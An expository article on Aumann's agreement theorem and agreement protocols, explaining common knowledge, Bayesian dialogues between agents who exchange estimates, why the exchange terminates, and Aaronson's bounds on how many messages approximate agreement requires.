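# Agreement protocols: how agents reach shared beliefs by exchanging estimates

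## What an agreement protocol is, and the theorem behind it

An agreement protocol is a set of rules for a conversation between agents who hold different information about the same question. The agents take turns stating only their current estimates of the answer, not their evidence or arguments. After each statement, the listeners revise their own estimates, and the conversation stops once the estimates are close. The subject grew out of game theory and economics in the 1970s. Computer scientists took it up in the 2000s, asking how long the conversation must last and how much calculation it requires.

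*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976), the paper that started the subject, illustrates the idea with a coin of unknown bias. Two people begin by treating every possible bias as equally likely. Each tosses the coin once in private, and one sees heads while the other sees tails. The person who saw heads puts the probability of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and the other puts it at 1/3. They tell each other these two numbers. If both know that each tossed exactly once, each can infer the other's result from the other's number. Both then know that the coin came up heads once and tails once, and they revise their estimates to 1/2.

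It is not always possible to work out the evidence from the announced figure. Suppose each person may have made several tosses, and neither knows how many the other made. Three heads in four tosses also lead to 2/3, and one head in four also leads to 1/3. Someone who hears "1/3" cannot tell whether it is based on one toss or four, and may be inclined to give their own tosses more weight. Some revision is clearly needed, but one revision may not make the two figures equal. Aumann's answer was that the figures will eventually be equal if the two people keep announcing their revised figures. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, later proved this for any finite set of possibilities.

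### The terms

A *state* is one complete description of how things might be, as far as the question is concerned. *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem* (Aaronson 2015), a talk to high-school students by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, gives an example with four states, in which an unseen person is an old man, an old woman, a young man or a young woman. An *event* is a set of states, so "the person is a woman" is the set containing the old woman and the young woman.

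The *common prior* is the probability distribution over states that all the agents held before they received any private information. In Aaronson's example it gives each of the four states probability 1/4.

An agent's *information partition* divides the states into cells, and the agent cannot tell apart states in the same cell. Suppose Alice finds out the person's sex and Bob finds out the person's age. Alice's cells are {old man, young man} and {old woman, young woman}, and Bob's are {old man, old woman} and {young man, young woman}. Each of them learns only which of their own cells contains the true state.

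An *estimate* is an agent's current expected value of a quantity, which for a yes-or-no event is the probability the agent assigns to it. The agent discards every state outside their cell and averages over the rest, using the prior as weights. If the person is an old woman, Alice's estimate for "woman" is 1 and Bob's is 1/2.

*Squared error* is the squared difference between an estimate and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Here Alice's squared error is 0 and Bob's is 1/4. An agent minimizes their average squared error by stating their expected value, and extra information can never raise that minimum. Squared error is therefore a convenient way to track how much the agents have learned.

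A fact is *common knowledge* when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class whose students all arrive knowing that the instructor will be late, though each may think that she alone knows it. The entry's term for this is mutual knowledge. The instructor's lateness becomes common knowledge only when one student says openly that the instructor will be late again.

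Because an infinite list of conditions is awkward to check, Aumann replaced it with a procedure that ends. It starts with the true state and adds every state that Alice cannot distinguish from it. Then, for each state on the list, it adds every state that Bob could not distinguish from that one. These two steps alternate, using Alice's cells and then Bob's, until the list stops growing. An event is common knowledge exactly when it holds in every state on the finished list, S. Each step corresponds to one more "knows that", so Alice knows that Bob knows something if it holds in every state on the list after the first two steps. In Aaronson's example, the list starts with the old woman, Alice's cell adds the young woman, and Bob's cells add both men. S therefore contains all four states, and Alice and Bob have common knowledge only of what was certain from the outset.

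### Aumann's theorem

Aumann proved that people with the same priors "cannot agree to disagree": if two agents have a common prior, and their estimates of an event's probability are common knowledge, then those estimates are equal. This holds even if the agents used entirely different evidence and neither knows what the other's evidence was.

He published the result "with some diffidence", because the mathematics is trivial once the definitions are in place. But Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) recalled in *Rational Dialogues* that when they came across the paper in the summer of 1977, neither they nor their adviser, the economist Kenneth Arrow, could believe it.

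The proof has four steps. In it, E is the event, P is the common prior, and S is the set of states that the chain from the true state reaches.

1. S consists of whole cells of Alice's partition. If the chain reaches one state in a cell, it also reaches the others, since Alice cannot tell them apart. For the same reason S consists of whole cells of Bob's partition.
2. Alice's estimate is common knowledge. Call it a. By the definition of common knowledge her estimate is a in every state in S, and so in every one of her cells inside S.
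3. In each of those cells, a is the fraction of the cell's probability that belongs to E. So P(E and the cell) = a × P(the cell). Adding this up over all of Alice's cells in S gives P(E and S) = a × P(S), which means that a is the probability of E given S.
4. Bob's estimate, b, is also common knowledge. The same sum over his cells shows that b is the probability of E given S as well. Hence a = b.

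The argument works because both agents average over the same set, S. Alice's evidence divides S into parts, and Bob's divides it differently. If each of Alice's parts has average a, then S as a whole has average a, and the same reasoning applies to Bob's parts and their average. These steps also work for the expected value of any quantity, such as next year's rainfall, and not only for the probability of a yes-or-no event like E.

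A weaker form of agreement still follows when the agents lack common knowledge of each other's exact estimates. Suppose Alice and Bob have common knowledge only that her estimate lies within one range and his within another. The average over S must then fall inside both ranges, so the ranges overlap, and the two estimates cannot differ by more than the combined width of the ranges. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) also relaxes the requirement of common knowledge, using two parameters that are zero in Aumann's case. The gap between the estimates then has a bound that depends on those parameters and on the widths of the ranges.

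### Knowing the other's figure is not enough

The theorem is false if its condition is shortened to "each agent knows the other's estimate", as Aumann showed with a four-state example. The states are equally likely, the event is {1, 4}, and the true state is 1. Alice's partition is {1, 2}, {3, 4}, and Bob's is {1, 2, 3}, {4}.

| State | Does the event happen? | Alice's cell | Alice's estimate | Bob's cell | Bob's estimate |
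|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (true) | Yes | {1, 2} | 1/2 | {1, 2, 3} | 1/3 |
| 2 | No | {1, 2} | 1/2 | {1, 2, 3} | 1/3 |
| 3 | No | {3, 4} | 1/2 | {1, 2, 3} | 1/3 |
| 4 | Yes | {3, 4} | 1/2 | {4} | 1 |

In state 1, Alice's estimate is 1/2 and Bob's is 1/3, even though each knows the other's estimate before either speaks. Alice knows that the state is 1 or 2, and Bob's estimate is 1/3 in both. Bob knows Alice's estimate because it is 1/2 in every state.

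The theorem does not apply because Bob's estimate is not common knowledge. Bob cannot rule out state 3, where Alice's cell would be {3, 4} and she would not know whether his estimate was 1/3 or 1. So Alice knows Bob's estimate, but Bob does not know that she knows it, and common knowledge requires both. The procedure for finding S leads to the same conclusion. Starting from state 1, Alice's cell adds state 2, Bob's cell adds state 3, and Alice's other cell adds state 4. S is therefore the whole set, and Bob's estimate is not the same throughout it.

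The proof fails at step 4, which requires Bob's estimate to be common knowledge. Alice's estimate is the same in all four states, so it must equal the event's overall probability, 1/2. Bob's estimate is 1/3 in three states and 1 in the fourth. These average to 1/2, but his estimate in any one state doesn't have to equal that average.

Bob's evidence is better than Alice's on the whole, but it happens to mislead him in state 1, the actual state. The event happens in that state, so his estimate of 1/3 has a squared error of 4/9, compared with 1/4 for Alice's. Averaged over all four states, his squared error is 1/6, while hers is still 1/4, which is what someone with no information would score.

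### Theorem, protocol and accuracy

Aumann's theorem describes a single moment, in which nobody speaks, learns anything or changes their mind. It applies only if the estimates are common knowledge, which is a demanding condition. *Aumann's theorem beyond ontology* (2026), which extends the theorem to quantum settings, points out that for a given prior, pair of partitions and pair of estimates, there may be no state in which the estimates are common knowledge. The four-state example is one such case.

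Two agents can also hold equal estimates for a moment without common knowledge of them, and those estimates can then diverge as the agents learn more. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) separates first agreement from "lasting agreement" because agents can fall in and out of agreement during a long exchange.

An agreement protocol is a process for producing the common knowledge that the theorem assumes. In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Aaronson (2005) described it as a sequence of rules, known to both agents, for turning what the speaker currently considers possible into a message. The simplest rule is "state your current estimate". The listener then rules out every state in which the speaker would have sent a different message, and becomes the next speaker. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis compared common knowledge and agreement to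 an economic equilibrium, and the dialogue to the adjustment process that leads to it.

Saying something aloud can matter even when the listener already knows it. The standard illustration is the muddy children puzzle, which Aaronson told in his talk. Two children have muddy foreheads, and each can see only the other's. A teacher announces that at least one of them is muddy, which both can already see, and asks whether either knows the state of their own forehead. Neither does. When the teacher asks again, both know, because each has reasoned that if their own forehead were clean, the other would have known the answer the first time. They could not have reasoned this way without the announcement.

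Similarly, in state 1 Alice learns nothing when Bob says "1/3", but he then knows that she has heard it, so he can learn something from her next reply that he could not learn from her first "1/2".

One exchange of estimates therefore may not produce agreement. It gives Alice and Bob common knowledge of the estimates they announced, but either of them may have revised their estimate in response and not yet announced the new one.

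Neither the theorem nor the protocol guarantees that the agreed estimate is accurate. Aaronson observed that two agents who ignored all their evidence and always answered 1/2 would agree before exchanging any messages. Even agents who use their evidence perfectly can agree on a poor estimate. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (2021) describes a case in which Alice and Bob agree on 1/2 from the start, although their combined information would reveal whether the answer is 0 or 1.

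Agents can also agree on a wrong estimate because their shared prior is wrong. Aumann's proof holds for any shared prior, even one that is badly wrong about the world. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) restates the theorem for agents whose prior is "common and correct", but the prior only needs to be common for their estimates to be equal.

### What the agents must share, and do

Alice can learn from Bob's figure only if she knows what he would have said in each state, which means that she has to know his partition. Aumann argued that this requires no extra assumption, because a full description of a state already includes what information each person receives in it. In the coin example, if Alice does not know how many tosses Bob made, the number of tosses becomes part of the state, and her uncertainty about his evidence becomes part of her uncertainty about which state is the true one.

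This requires a much larger set of states. If each agent's brain stores a certain number of bits, an agent would seem to need a bigger brain to reason about every possible condition of both brains. Aaronson raised this objection and left it unresolved, though he noted that only a tiny part of what anyone knows is likely to be relevant to a given conversation.

Three other assumptions are harder to build into the definitions, and one of them is the common prior. Step 3 of the proof uses the same P for both agents. If each had their own, Alice and Bob would average over S with different weights, and their results would not have to match. Aumann took the assumption from the game theorist John Harsanyi, who held that differences in people's probabilities should come only from differences in their information. Aumann acknowledged that his theorem might count as evidence against this view, since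 people who respect each other's opinions do disagree heartily.

The agents must also update exactly, and have common knowledge that they all do so. Aumann thought real people were likely to fail this condition, since they may admire each other's judgment and still suspect each other of systematic bias. An agent with that suspicion can attribute a disagreement to the other's faulty reasoning and keep their own estimate. Exact updating also takes a lot of computation, since there can be 2ⁿ states to average over if each is described by n yes-or-no facts.

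Only the protocol requires honest reporting, since nobody reports anything in the theorem itself. A listener rules out states on the assumption that the speaker followed the protocol. If Bob misreports his estimate, Alice will rule out the wrong states, possibly including the true one, and all her later estimates will be based on that mistake.

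## Running the basic exchange

In the simplest agreement protocol, the agents take turns announcing their exact current estimates. Aaronson calls it the economists' "standard protocol", and Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis call the resulting conversation a Bayesian dialogue. With two agents it works like this:

1. Alice and Bob fix the question. They share a prior, and each knows what evidence the other might have received, though not what the other did receive.
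2. Alice states her current estimate.
3. Bob goes through the states he still considers possible and works out what Alice would have said in each. He discards every state in which she would have said something else.
4. Bob averages over the remaining states, using the prior as weights, and states the result as his own estimate.
5. Alice treats Bob's figure in the same way and states her new estimate.
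6. They keep taking turns until a reply would have been the same in every state that the earlier messages leave open.

Step 3 becomes harder as the conversation goes on. Alice's second figure depends on what she learned from Bob's first, so for each state Bob has to work out both what she would have known at the start and what she would have concluded from his reply.

### The four-state example, played to the end

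In Aumann's four-state example, the event is {1, 4}, Alice's cells are {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and Bob's are {1, 2, 3} and {4}. The table shows what each would say in each state.

| State | Alice's first message | Bob's first message | Alice's second message | Bob's second message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (true) | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

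Alice opens with 1/2. She would have said this in any state, so Bob learns nothing and replies with his original 1/3. In state 4 he would have said 1, so his reply rules out state 4. Alice already knew that the state was 1 or 2, so she says 1/2 again.

This time Bob learns something from her 1/2. If the state were 3, she would at first have been unable to tell it from state 4. Bob's reply would then have ruled out state 4, and she would have answered 0. Because she answered 1/2, Bob can rule out state 3, which leaves him with states 1 and 2, and he moves to 1/2.

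Alice announced the same estimate twice, but Bob learned something only from the second announcement. What a listener can learn from a message depends on what the speaker would have said if she had different information, and Bob's reply had changed that. An agent therefore has to report its estimate even when it has not changed. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis suggest treating silence as a repetition of the speaker's last estimate. This works only if the listener can tell that a turn has passed, which may be impossible when both agents stay silent.

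### Why the exchange ends

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that the exchange always ends in agreement if each agent's partition has finitely many cells. *Rational Dialogs* (Polemarchakis, 2016) gives a short version of the argument. The argument is easiest to follow with an imagined outside observer, who holds the common prior and hears every message but has no private information. The observer keeps a list of the states that fit everything said so far.

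Suppose Bob has just announced his estimate. The list now contains only states in which he would have given that figure, so his estimate is the same throughout the list. Then Alice announces hers. If her figure shortens the list, the conversation has made progress. If it does not, her estimate is also the same throughout the list. Both estimates are then common knowledge, and by Aumann's theorem they are equal.

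So every message after the first either removes a state or confirms that the agents already agree, and a finite list can shrink only so many times. The first message is an exception because Bob has not yet spoken, which is why Alice's uninformative opening did not end the four-state exchange. Polemarchakis adds that the number of rounds cannot exceed the number of cells in the first speaker's partition. Alice has two cells, and the exchange took two rounds. (Later work found limits that do not grow with the amount of evidence.)

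Most exchanges would be much shorter if the agents could state their estimates with unlimited precision. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found that "with probability 1" a single step brings the agents to the estimate they would have reached by exchanging their evidence directly. Longer exchanges depend on exact ties, such as Alice's estimate being 1/2 in both of her cells. Suppose the prior gave state 1 a probability of 0.26 and state 2 a probability of 0.24, leaving the others at 0.25. Alice would then say 0.52 in one cell and 0.50 in the other. Bob would learn which cell she was in from her first message and move to 0.52 at once. But this works only if both of them know the prior to two decimal places and treat 0.52 and 0.50 as different, because rounding brings the ties back.

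When there are ties, the outcome can depend on who speaks first. In an example from Polemarchakis, Alice learns the row, Bob learns the column, and the six combinations are equally likely. Each entry below is the probability of the event given that combination. (He allows a range of values for the last entry, and 1/2 is one of them.)

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 (true combination) | 0 | 0 |
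| Row 2 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

With the same evidence, Alice and Bob can agree on different estimates depending on who speaks first. If Alice starts, she says 1/3. She would have said 1/2 in row 2, so Bob now knows the row as well as the column, and he announces 1. Alice adopts his estimate, and both are certain. If Bob starts, he says 1/2. He would have said the same in column 2, so Alice can rule out only column 3, and her estimate becomes 1/2. She would also have reached 1/2 in row 2, so Bob learns nothing from her answer and the exchange ends with both at 1/2.

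A public announcement can also make the exchange less informative, even if it contains only what both agents already know. Polemarchakis describes a case in which Alice's opening figure of 1/2 would reveal her evidence, because any other evidence would have led her to 1/3 or 0. An official then publicly rules out a possibility that both agents had privately ruled out. The evidence that would have led Alice to 1/3 would now lead her to 1/2 as well, so her figure no longer identifies her evidence, and the two agree on 1/2 instead of reaching certainty.

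### Long standoffs and sudden agreement

Two agents can repeat conflicting estimates for a long time before they agree. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that for any number of steps, there is an example in which neither estimate changes until the last step. The next table gives, in whole numbers, a small example from their 2023 paper. Alice again learns the row and Bob the column. The entries are the relative weights of states in which the answer is yes or no, and blank combinations have probability zero.

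| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 27 yes, 9 no (true combination) | | | | |
| Row 2 | | 27 yes | 9 no | | |
| Row 3 | 72 no | 216 yes | | | |
| Row 4 | | | 3 yes | | 1 no |
| Row 5 | | 729 no | | 2,187 yes | |

- Alice says 3/4. Every row gives 3/4, so Bob learns nothing.
- Bob says 1/4. This rules out columns 4 and 5, where he would have been certain.
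- Alice says 3/4. Without those columns, row 4 contains only "yes" and row 5 only "no", so she would have been certain in either. Her answer rules them out.
- Bob says 1/4. Columns 2 and 3 now contain only "yes" and only "no", so his answer rules them out.
- Alice says 3/4. All that remains of row 3 is "no", so this rules out row 3.
- Bob says 3/4, since only the top-left combination is left.

Each time a speaker repeated an estimate, the listener learned that the speaker was still not certain. A reader of the transcript who missed this would think Bob had ignored Alice twice and then given in without hearing anything new. From the start, Alice knew everything Bob knew, because her row has only one possible column. But Bob could not simply defer to her, because she would also have opened with 3/4 in row 3, where the answer would have been no.

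Such a long standoff was unlikely. The true combination had a prior probability of 36 in 3,280, or about 1%. About two times in three, Bob's first reply would have been 0 or 1, which would have settled the matter immediately.

Polemarchakis proved that any finite sequence of estimates strictly between 0 and 1 can occur in a Bayesian dialogue, provided that the last two are equal, so standoffs are only one of many possibilities. In 2023 Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis gave a different proof of a similar result, which builds the conversation backwards from the final agreement. To add a message at the start, they add states in which the other agent would be certain of the answer. They weight these states so that the new first speaker gives the desired estimate whatever their evidence, which means the message reveals nothing. The other agent's reply is not 0 or 1, so it rules out the added states,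 and the rest of the conversation proceeds as before.

One sequence that Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis built in this way is 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 3/4, 3/4. The agents appear to agree for four messages, then both move to 3/4. An agent can be 99.9999% sure of one thing and, at the next turn, 99.9999% sure of the opposite. But if one agent says 0 or 1, the other must agree at once, because complete certainty amounts to claiming a proof.

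One therefore cannot tell from a finite transcript that two people reasoned badly, unless one of them claimed certainty and the other did not accept that claim. But the theorem allows any prior that fits the transcript, however contrived, so an erratic conversation may still be unlikely under the agents' actual prior.

Infinite conversations are more constrained. In *Monologues, dialogues, and common priors*, Di Tillio, Lehrer and Samet (2022) looked for a way to tell from a record of estimates alone that two agents do not share a prior. Their agents report simultaneously at each stage. Their test is based on the idea that agents with a common prior differ only in their information, so a sequence that takes Alice's estimates at some stages and Bob's at the others should look like the estimates of one person learning over time.

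For estimates that stay a fixed distance away from 0 and 1, this means that the gaps between the two reports must add up to a finite total if the agents share a prior and the conversation had a positive probability of unfolding as it did. Gaps of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on meet this condition because they add up to 1, but gaps of 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on don't, because their total grows without limit. So agents can converge on the same estimate but do so too slowly to have started from the same prior. Nobody could apply this test to a real conversation, however, because any finite part of a dialogue is consistent with a common prior.

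If the set of states can be of any size, even an endless sequence of messages may be too short for agents to reach consensus. *Learning to agree over large state spaces* (2022) drops the limits on the number of states, but guarantees consensus only if the agents can carry on a dialogue of "transfinite length", one that continues after infinitely many messages.

### What a speaker should expect to hear back

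Suppose Alice and Bob each toss the coin of unknown bias once, and both know this. Alice sees heads and reports 2/3. By her estimate, there is a 2/3 chance that Bob also saw heads, in which case he will know of two heads in two tosses and report 3/4. Otherwise he will know of one head and one tail and report 1/2. The average of his possible replies, weighted by their chances, is 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, the same as her report.

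Aaronson states as a general rule that an agent who has just reported an estimate should expect the listener's next estimate to equal it, on average. Alice's estimate is the average over all the states in which she would have reported it. Once Bob hears it, his own evidence divides those states into smaller groups. This does not change the overall average, so the average of his possible next estimates must equal her estimate.

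In Aaronson's example, Alice and Bob discuss whether anyone will build useful quantum computers by 2050. Bob puts the chance at 5%, and Alice replies with 90%. Alice should now expect Bob to go to 90%, not just to 10% or 15% out of respect for a friend's judgment, because her estimate already takes his into account. She considered what evidence could have led him to say 5%, and her own evidence outweighed it. Bob might say 85% or 95%, depending on what else he knows, but she has no reason to expect a figure below hers rather than above it.

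Bob can still move much less in a particular case. Kong and Schoenebeck (2022), in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*, give an election example in which Alice says 90% and Bob moves from 10% to only 30%. Such small moves must be rare because Bob's estimate can never exceed 100%. If his replies are to average 90%, at most one in seven can be 30% or lower.

In an ordinary argument, each side can usually predict that the other will stay close to their starting position. Alice, for example, would bet that Bob's next estimate will be well below 90%. If she would win that bet on average, they are not following the protocol or do not share a prior.

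Splitting the difference fails for the same reason. If Bob always moved halfway, Alice would know in advance that his next estimate would be 47.5%. Averaging also goes wrong when the agents' evidence points the same way. If Alice and Bob each see heads, both start at 2/3, so the average is also 2/3. The right answer given two heads is 3/4, which is higher than either first estimate.

Aaronson's wording of the rule omits a qualification. The average covers every state in which Alice would have given the same figure, including some she may be able to rule out. In the four-state example, she says 1/2 and knows that Bob will answer 1/3. In her other cell, she would also say 1/2 but would expect Bob's answer to average 2/3. An observer who has heard only "1/2" cannot tell which cell she is in, and so expects Bob's answer to average 1/2. The coin example avoids this problem because "2/3" reveals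 exactly what Alice saw.

The economist Robin Hanson, to whom Aaronson credits the rule, proved a version that holds without the qualification. In *Disagreement is unpredictable*, Hanson (2002) writes that rational agents "cannot publicly anticipate the direction in which other agents will disagree with ...". The word "publicly" matters. If Alice told Bob in the four-state example that she expected his next figure to be lower than hers, he would realize that she was in the cell {1, 2} and say 1/2 instead of 1/3, which would remove the disagreement.

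Hanson's result holds at any point in a conversation, even when agents receive new private evidence, which can prevent their estimates from ever converging. He therefore thought it would be easier to test on real people than theorems about the end of a conversation, "although far from easy".

### Mistakes that break the procedure

One mistake is to treat a report as just a number and ignore what it implies about the sender's evidence. For example, if Bob took Alice's second report of 1/2 as stubbornness or mere repetition, he would never rule out state 3 and would stay at 1/3 however many times she repeated it.

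Another mistake is to count shared evidence twice. Suppose Alice and Bob both report 2/3 after seeing heads, but they were watching the same toss. The right estimate is still 2/3, and Bob would be wrong to move to 3/4 as if Alice had seen a second toss. If he doesn't know whether they watched the same toss, his prior should include that uncertainty. Suppose he initially thinks the two possibilities are equally likely. Matching results are more likely if there was only one toss, so the chance that they watched the same one rises to 3/5, and his estimate should be 3/5 × 2/3 + 2/5 × 3/4 = 7/10. Kong and Schoenebeck point out that in models where agents simply average their neighbors' figures, the agents never consider how their neighbors' information is linked.

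The agents can also stop too early. After one round of the four-state example, Alice is at 1/2 and Bob at 1/3, and they have yet to exchange the message that will bring them to agreement. Matching estimates don't mean it is safe to stop either, as the four identical reports of 1/4 showed. Before stopping, the agents have to check that the latest reply would have been the same in every state still open. If one of those states would have produced a different reply, the listener has just learned something and may change their estimate.

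## How many messages to allow and what each must carry

The standard protocol always ends, but the proof gives little idea of how long it will take. It bounds the number of rounds only by the number of cells in the first speaker's partition, which can be enormous. If Alice knows the answers to n yes-or-no questions, her partition has 2ⁿ cells, which is more than a million for n = 20.

In *The Communication Cost of Agreement*, the text of a talk, Aaronson (2004) describes his proof that there is a limit on how many messages two agents need to reach agreement. The limit depends on how closely and how reliably they want to agree, not on how much they know. He had first guessed that in some cases the agents would have to exchange almost everything they knew, even to agree approximately. That would have explained why honest, rational people go on disagreeing, since nobody has time for such a conversation.

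### Agreeing closely, most of the time

Two agents *(ε, δ)-agree* if their estimates differ by more than ε with probability at most δ. If a is Alice's estimate and b is Bob's, this means Pr(|a − b| > ε) ≤ δ. For example, if ε and δ are both 0.1, the estimates must be within 0.1 of each other with probability at least 0.9.

The probability comes from the common prior, so it covers every situation the agents might have been in, not just the actual one. In the four-state example, the gap before anyone speaks is 1/6 in states 1, 2 and 3 and 1/2 in state 4. Only state 4 has a gap above 0.2, and its probability is 1/4, so Alice and Bob (0.2, 0.25)-agree from the start.

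Exact agreement can take far more communication. Aaronson points out that if each agent has n bits of evidence, they may have to send each other all of it, for a total of 2n bits. He conjectured that some questions would still take a number of bits proportional to n even if the agents allowed a gap but no exceptions (δ = 0). The long standoff in the last section shows why exceptions matter. It kept the agents far apart for several messages, but the evidence that caused it was very unlikely.

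In his view, approximate agreement is the more fundamental idea anyway. He gives the example of two people estimating the probability that unchecked global warming will raise sea levels by at least 30 centimeters by 2100. If any two people could talk for an hour and, with probability 3/4, end up with estimates within 1/4 of each other, he says, the world would already be very different.

Because δ depends on the agents' own prior, the guarantee means only that both agents expect, before they start talking, to end up close together. If their prior is badly wrong, the true state may be one they considered almost impossible, and the guarantee then gives no assurance that they will end up close.

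### Why 1/(δε²) messages are enough

Aaronson proved that agents using the standard protocol (ε, δ)-agree after at most 1/(δε²) messages. His proof tracks the *mean square* of each agent's estimate, which is the square of the estimate the agent would give in each state, averaged over the states using the prior as weights.

The mean square is higher for agents with better information. Suppose an event has a prior probability of 1/2. An agent with no evidence says 1/2 in every state, so the mean square is 1/4. An agent who always knows the answer says 0 half the time and 1 the other half, so the mean square is 1/2.

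The proof goes as follows.

1. Alice announces her estimate, a, and Bob updates his to b. Over all the states in which she would have announced a, the average of b is a. This is the rule from the last section about what a speaker should expect to hear back.
2. It follows that the average of a × b over all states equals the average of a².
3. The average of (b − a)² is the average of b², minus twice the average of a × b, plus the average of a². By step 2, this equals the average of b² minus the average of a². So Bob's mean square exceeds Alice's by exactly the average squared gap between them.
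4. If they do not yet (ε, δ)-agree, the gap is larger than ε with probability greater than δ. The average squared gap is then more than δε².
5. Bob announces b, Alice updates, and the same reasoning applies with the roles reversed. Each message therefore raises the mean square by more than δε² for as long as the agents disagree.
6. Estimates lie between 0 and 1, so the mean square cannot exceed 1. It can rise by δε² at most 1/(δε²) times.

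The four-state example shows the mean square rising and then stopping.

| Latest message | Who updates | Estimates in states 1, 2, 3, 4 | Mean square | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | (Alice's starting estimates) | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/4 | |
| Alice's first | Bob | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1 | 1/3 | 1/12 |
| Bob's first | Alice | 1/2, 1/2, 0, 1 | 3/8 | 1/24 |
| Alice's second | Bob | 1/2, 1/2, 0, 1 | 3/8 | 0 |

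For a yes-or-no event, when the mean square of the estimate rises, its average squared error falls by the same amount, here from 1/4 to 1/6 to 1/8. Disagreement can't last because each message sent while the agents disagree makes the listener better informed than the speaker was, and the error can't fall below zero.

The 1/ε² arises because random steps mostly cancel out. While the agents are about ε apart, each message moves the listener's estimate by about ε, in a direction the speaker cannot predict. Covering a distance of 1 in random up-or-down steps of length ε takes about 1/ε² steps, rather than 1/ε. An estimate stops moving once it reaches 0 or 1.

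The limit grows quickly as the agents ask for more precision. Halving δ doubles it, and halving ε quadruples it.

| ε | δ | Most messages needed, 1/(δε²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 64 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 125 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 4,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 100,000 |

These are worst-case upper bounds that hold for every question and prior, including very contrived ones. Ordinary questions usually need only a number of steps proportional to log(1/ε), Aaronson said in his talk, and Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found that a single exact estimate is often enough to reach agreement.

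A tighter bound on how much the mean square can rise cuts every ceiling in the table by a factor of four. Let p be the expected value of the quantity under the prior. The mean square starts at p² or higher and never exceeds p, so it can rise by at most p − p², which is at most 1/4. The limit is lower for unlikely events. With a prior probability of 5%, it is 0.0475, and agents with ε = δ = 0.1 need fewer than 50 messages.

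The proof does not use the amount of evidence, which is possible only because the agents are trying to agree, not to be right. If the answer depends on both agents' evidence in a completely random way, getting within 1/10 of the right answer takes a number of bits proportional to n, the amount of evidence. But the same two agents may agree almost at once, on an estimate close to 1/2.

### Sending two bits instead of a number

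A limit on the number of messages does little to restrict communication if each message can be any length. An exact estimate may have endless decimal places, which can carry a lot of evidence. In the last section, the difference between 0.52 and 0.50 was enough to reveal Alice's cell.

Aaronson therefore replaced the exact figure with a choice of three words. The words compare the speaker's estimate with that of the outside observer from the last section, who hears only the messages. Alice and Bob both know everything that the observer would know, so they can both work out the observer's estimate at any point. The speaker then says:

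- "high", if their own estimate is more than ε/4 above the observer's;
- "low", if it is more than ε/4 below;
- "medium" otherwise.

Each message is "low", "medium" or "high", so two bits are enough to send it. In the four-state example with ε = 0.2, the threshold is 0.05 and the observer's estimate starts at 1/2. Alice is also at 1/2, so she says "medium". Bob is at 1/3 and says "low", which rules out state 4 and moves the observer to 1/3. Alice is still at 1/2, so she now says "high". In state 3 she would have been at 0 and said "low", so Bob can rule out state 3 and move to 1/2. Both agents now have the same estimates they reached by exchanging full figures.

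The limit on the number of messages is still proportional to 1/(δε²). To see why, suppose that it is Alice's turn and the agents do not yet (ε, δ)-agree. Whenever they are more than ε apart, at least one of them must be more than ε/2 from the observer. So either Alice or Bob is that far from the observer with probability at least δ/2. There are three cases:

- Alice is the one far from the observer. She then says "high" or "low" with probability at least δ/2. After "high", the observer's new estimate is an average of figures that are all more than ε/4 above the old one, so it rises by more than ε/4. After "low", it falls by more than ε/4. The observer's mean square goes up by more than (δ/2) × (ε/4)², or δε²/32.
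- Bob is the one far from the observer, and after Alice's message he is still more than ε/4 away with probability at least δ/4. His reply then moves the observer in the same way, and the observer's mean square goes up by more than δε²/64.
- Bob is the one far from the observer, but Alice's message brings the two closer together. Then either his estimate or the observer's has moved by more than ε/8 with probability greater than δ/8, and the mean square of whichever moved has gone up by more than δε²/512.

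Every round therefore raises the mean square of Alice's, Bob's or the observer's estimate by more than δε²/512. None of the three mean squares can exceed 1, so the protocol lasts at most 3 × 512/(δε²) rounds, or 3,072/(δε²) messages at two per round. The factor of 3,072 comes from keeping the messages short, and Aaronson did not try to reduce it.

For ε = δ = 0.1, the ceiling is about 3.1 million messages, or 6.1 million bits. If each agent has less than about 3 million bits of evidence, roughly the text of a short novel, they could send each other all of it in fewer bits. An actual exchange may be far shorter, but with these constants the guarantee is useful only to agents with more evidence than this.

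In his talk, Aaronson used an even shorter message, a single bit reporting whether the speaker's estimate was above or below the observer's. The "medium" option ensures that "high" always means a gap of at least ε/4. Without it, "above" could cover a few large gaps and many tiny ones, and hearing it would then hardly change the observer's estimate.

### What no protocol can avoid

Some questions require a minimum amount of communication, however well the agents choose their messages. Suppose Alice and Bob are each given a whole number between 1 and 2ⁿ, with every number equally likely, and they have to estimate the average of the two as a fraction of 2ⁿ. If Alice sends t bits, she can divide her possible numbers into at most 2ᵗ groups. Bob learns only which group her number is in and has to guess where in the group it lies. To bring his estimate within ε of hers, the groups must be small,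 so t must be about log₂(1/ε).

Aaronson proved that each agent must send at least log₂((1 − δ)/ε) − 2 bits. For ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.1, that is 8 bits each. With the same settings, the standard protocol needs at most 10 million messages. He could not prove a higher minimum that applies to every protocol, and he left open whether any question requires every protocol to use a number of bits that grows like a power of 1/ε.

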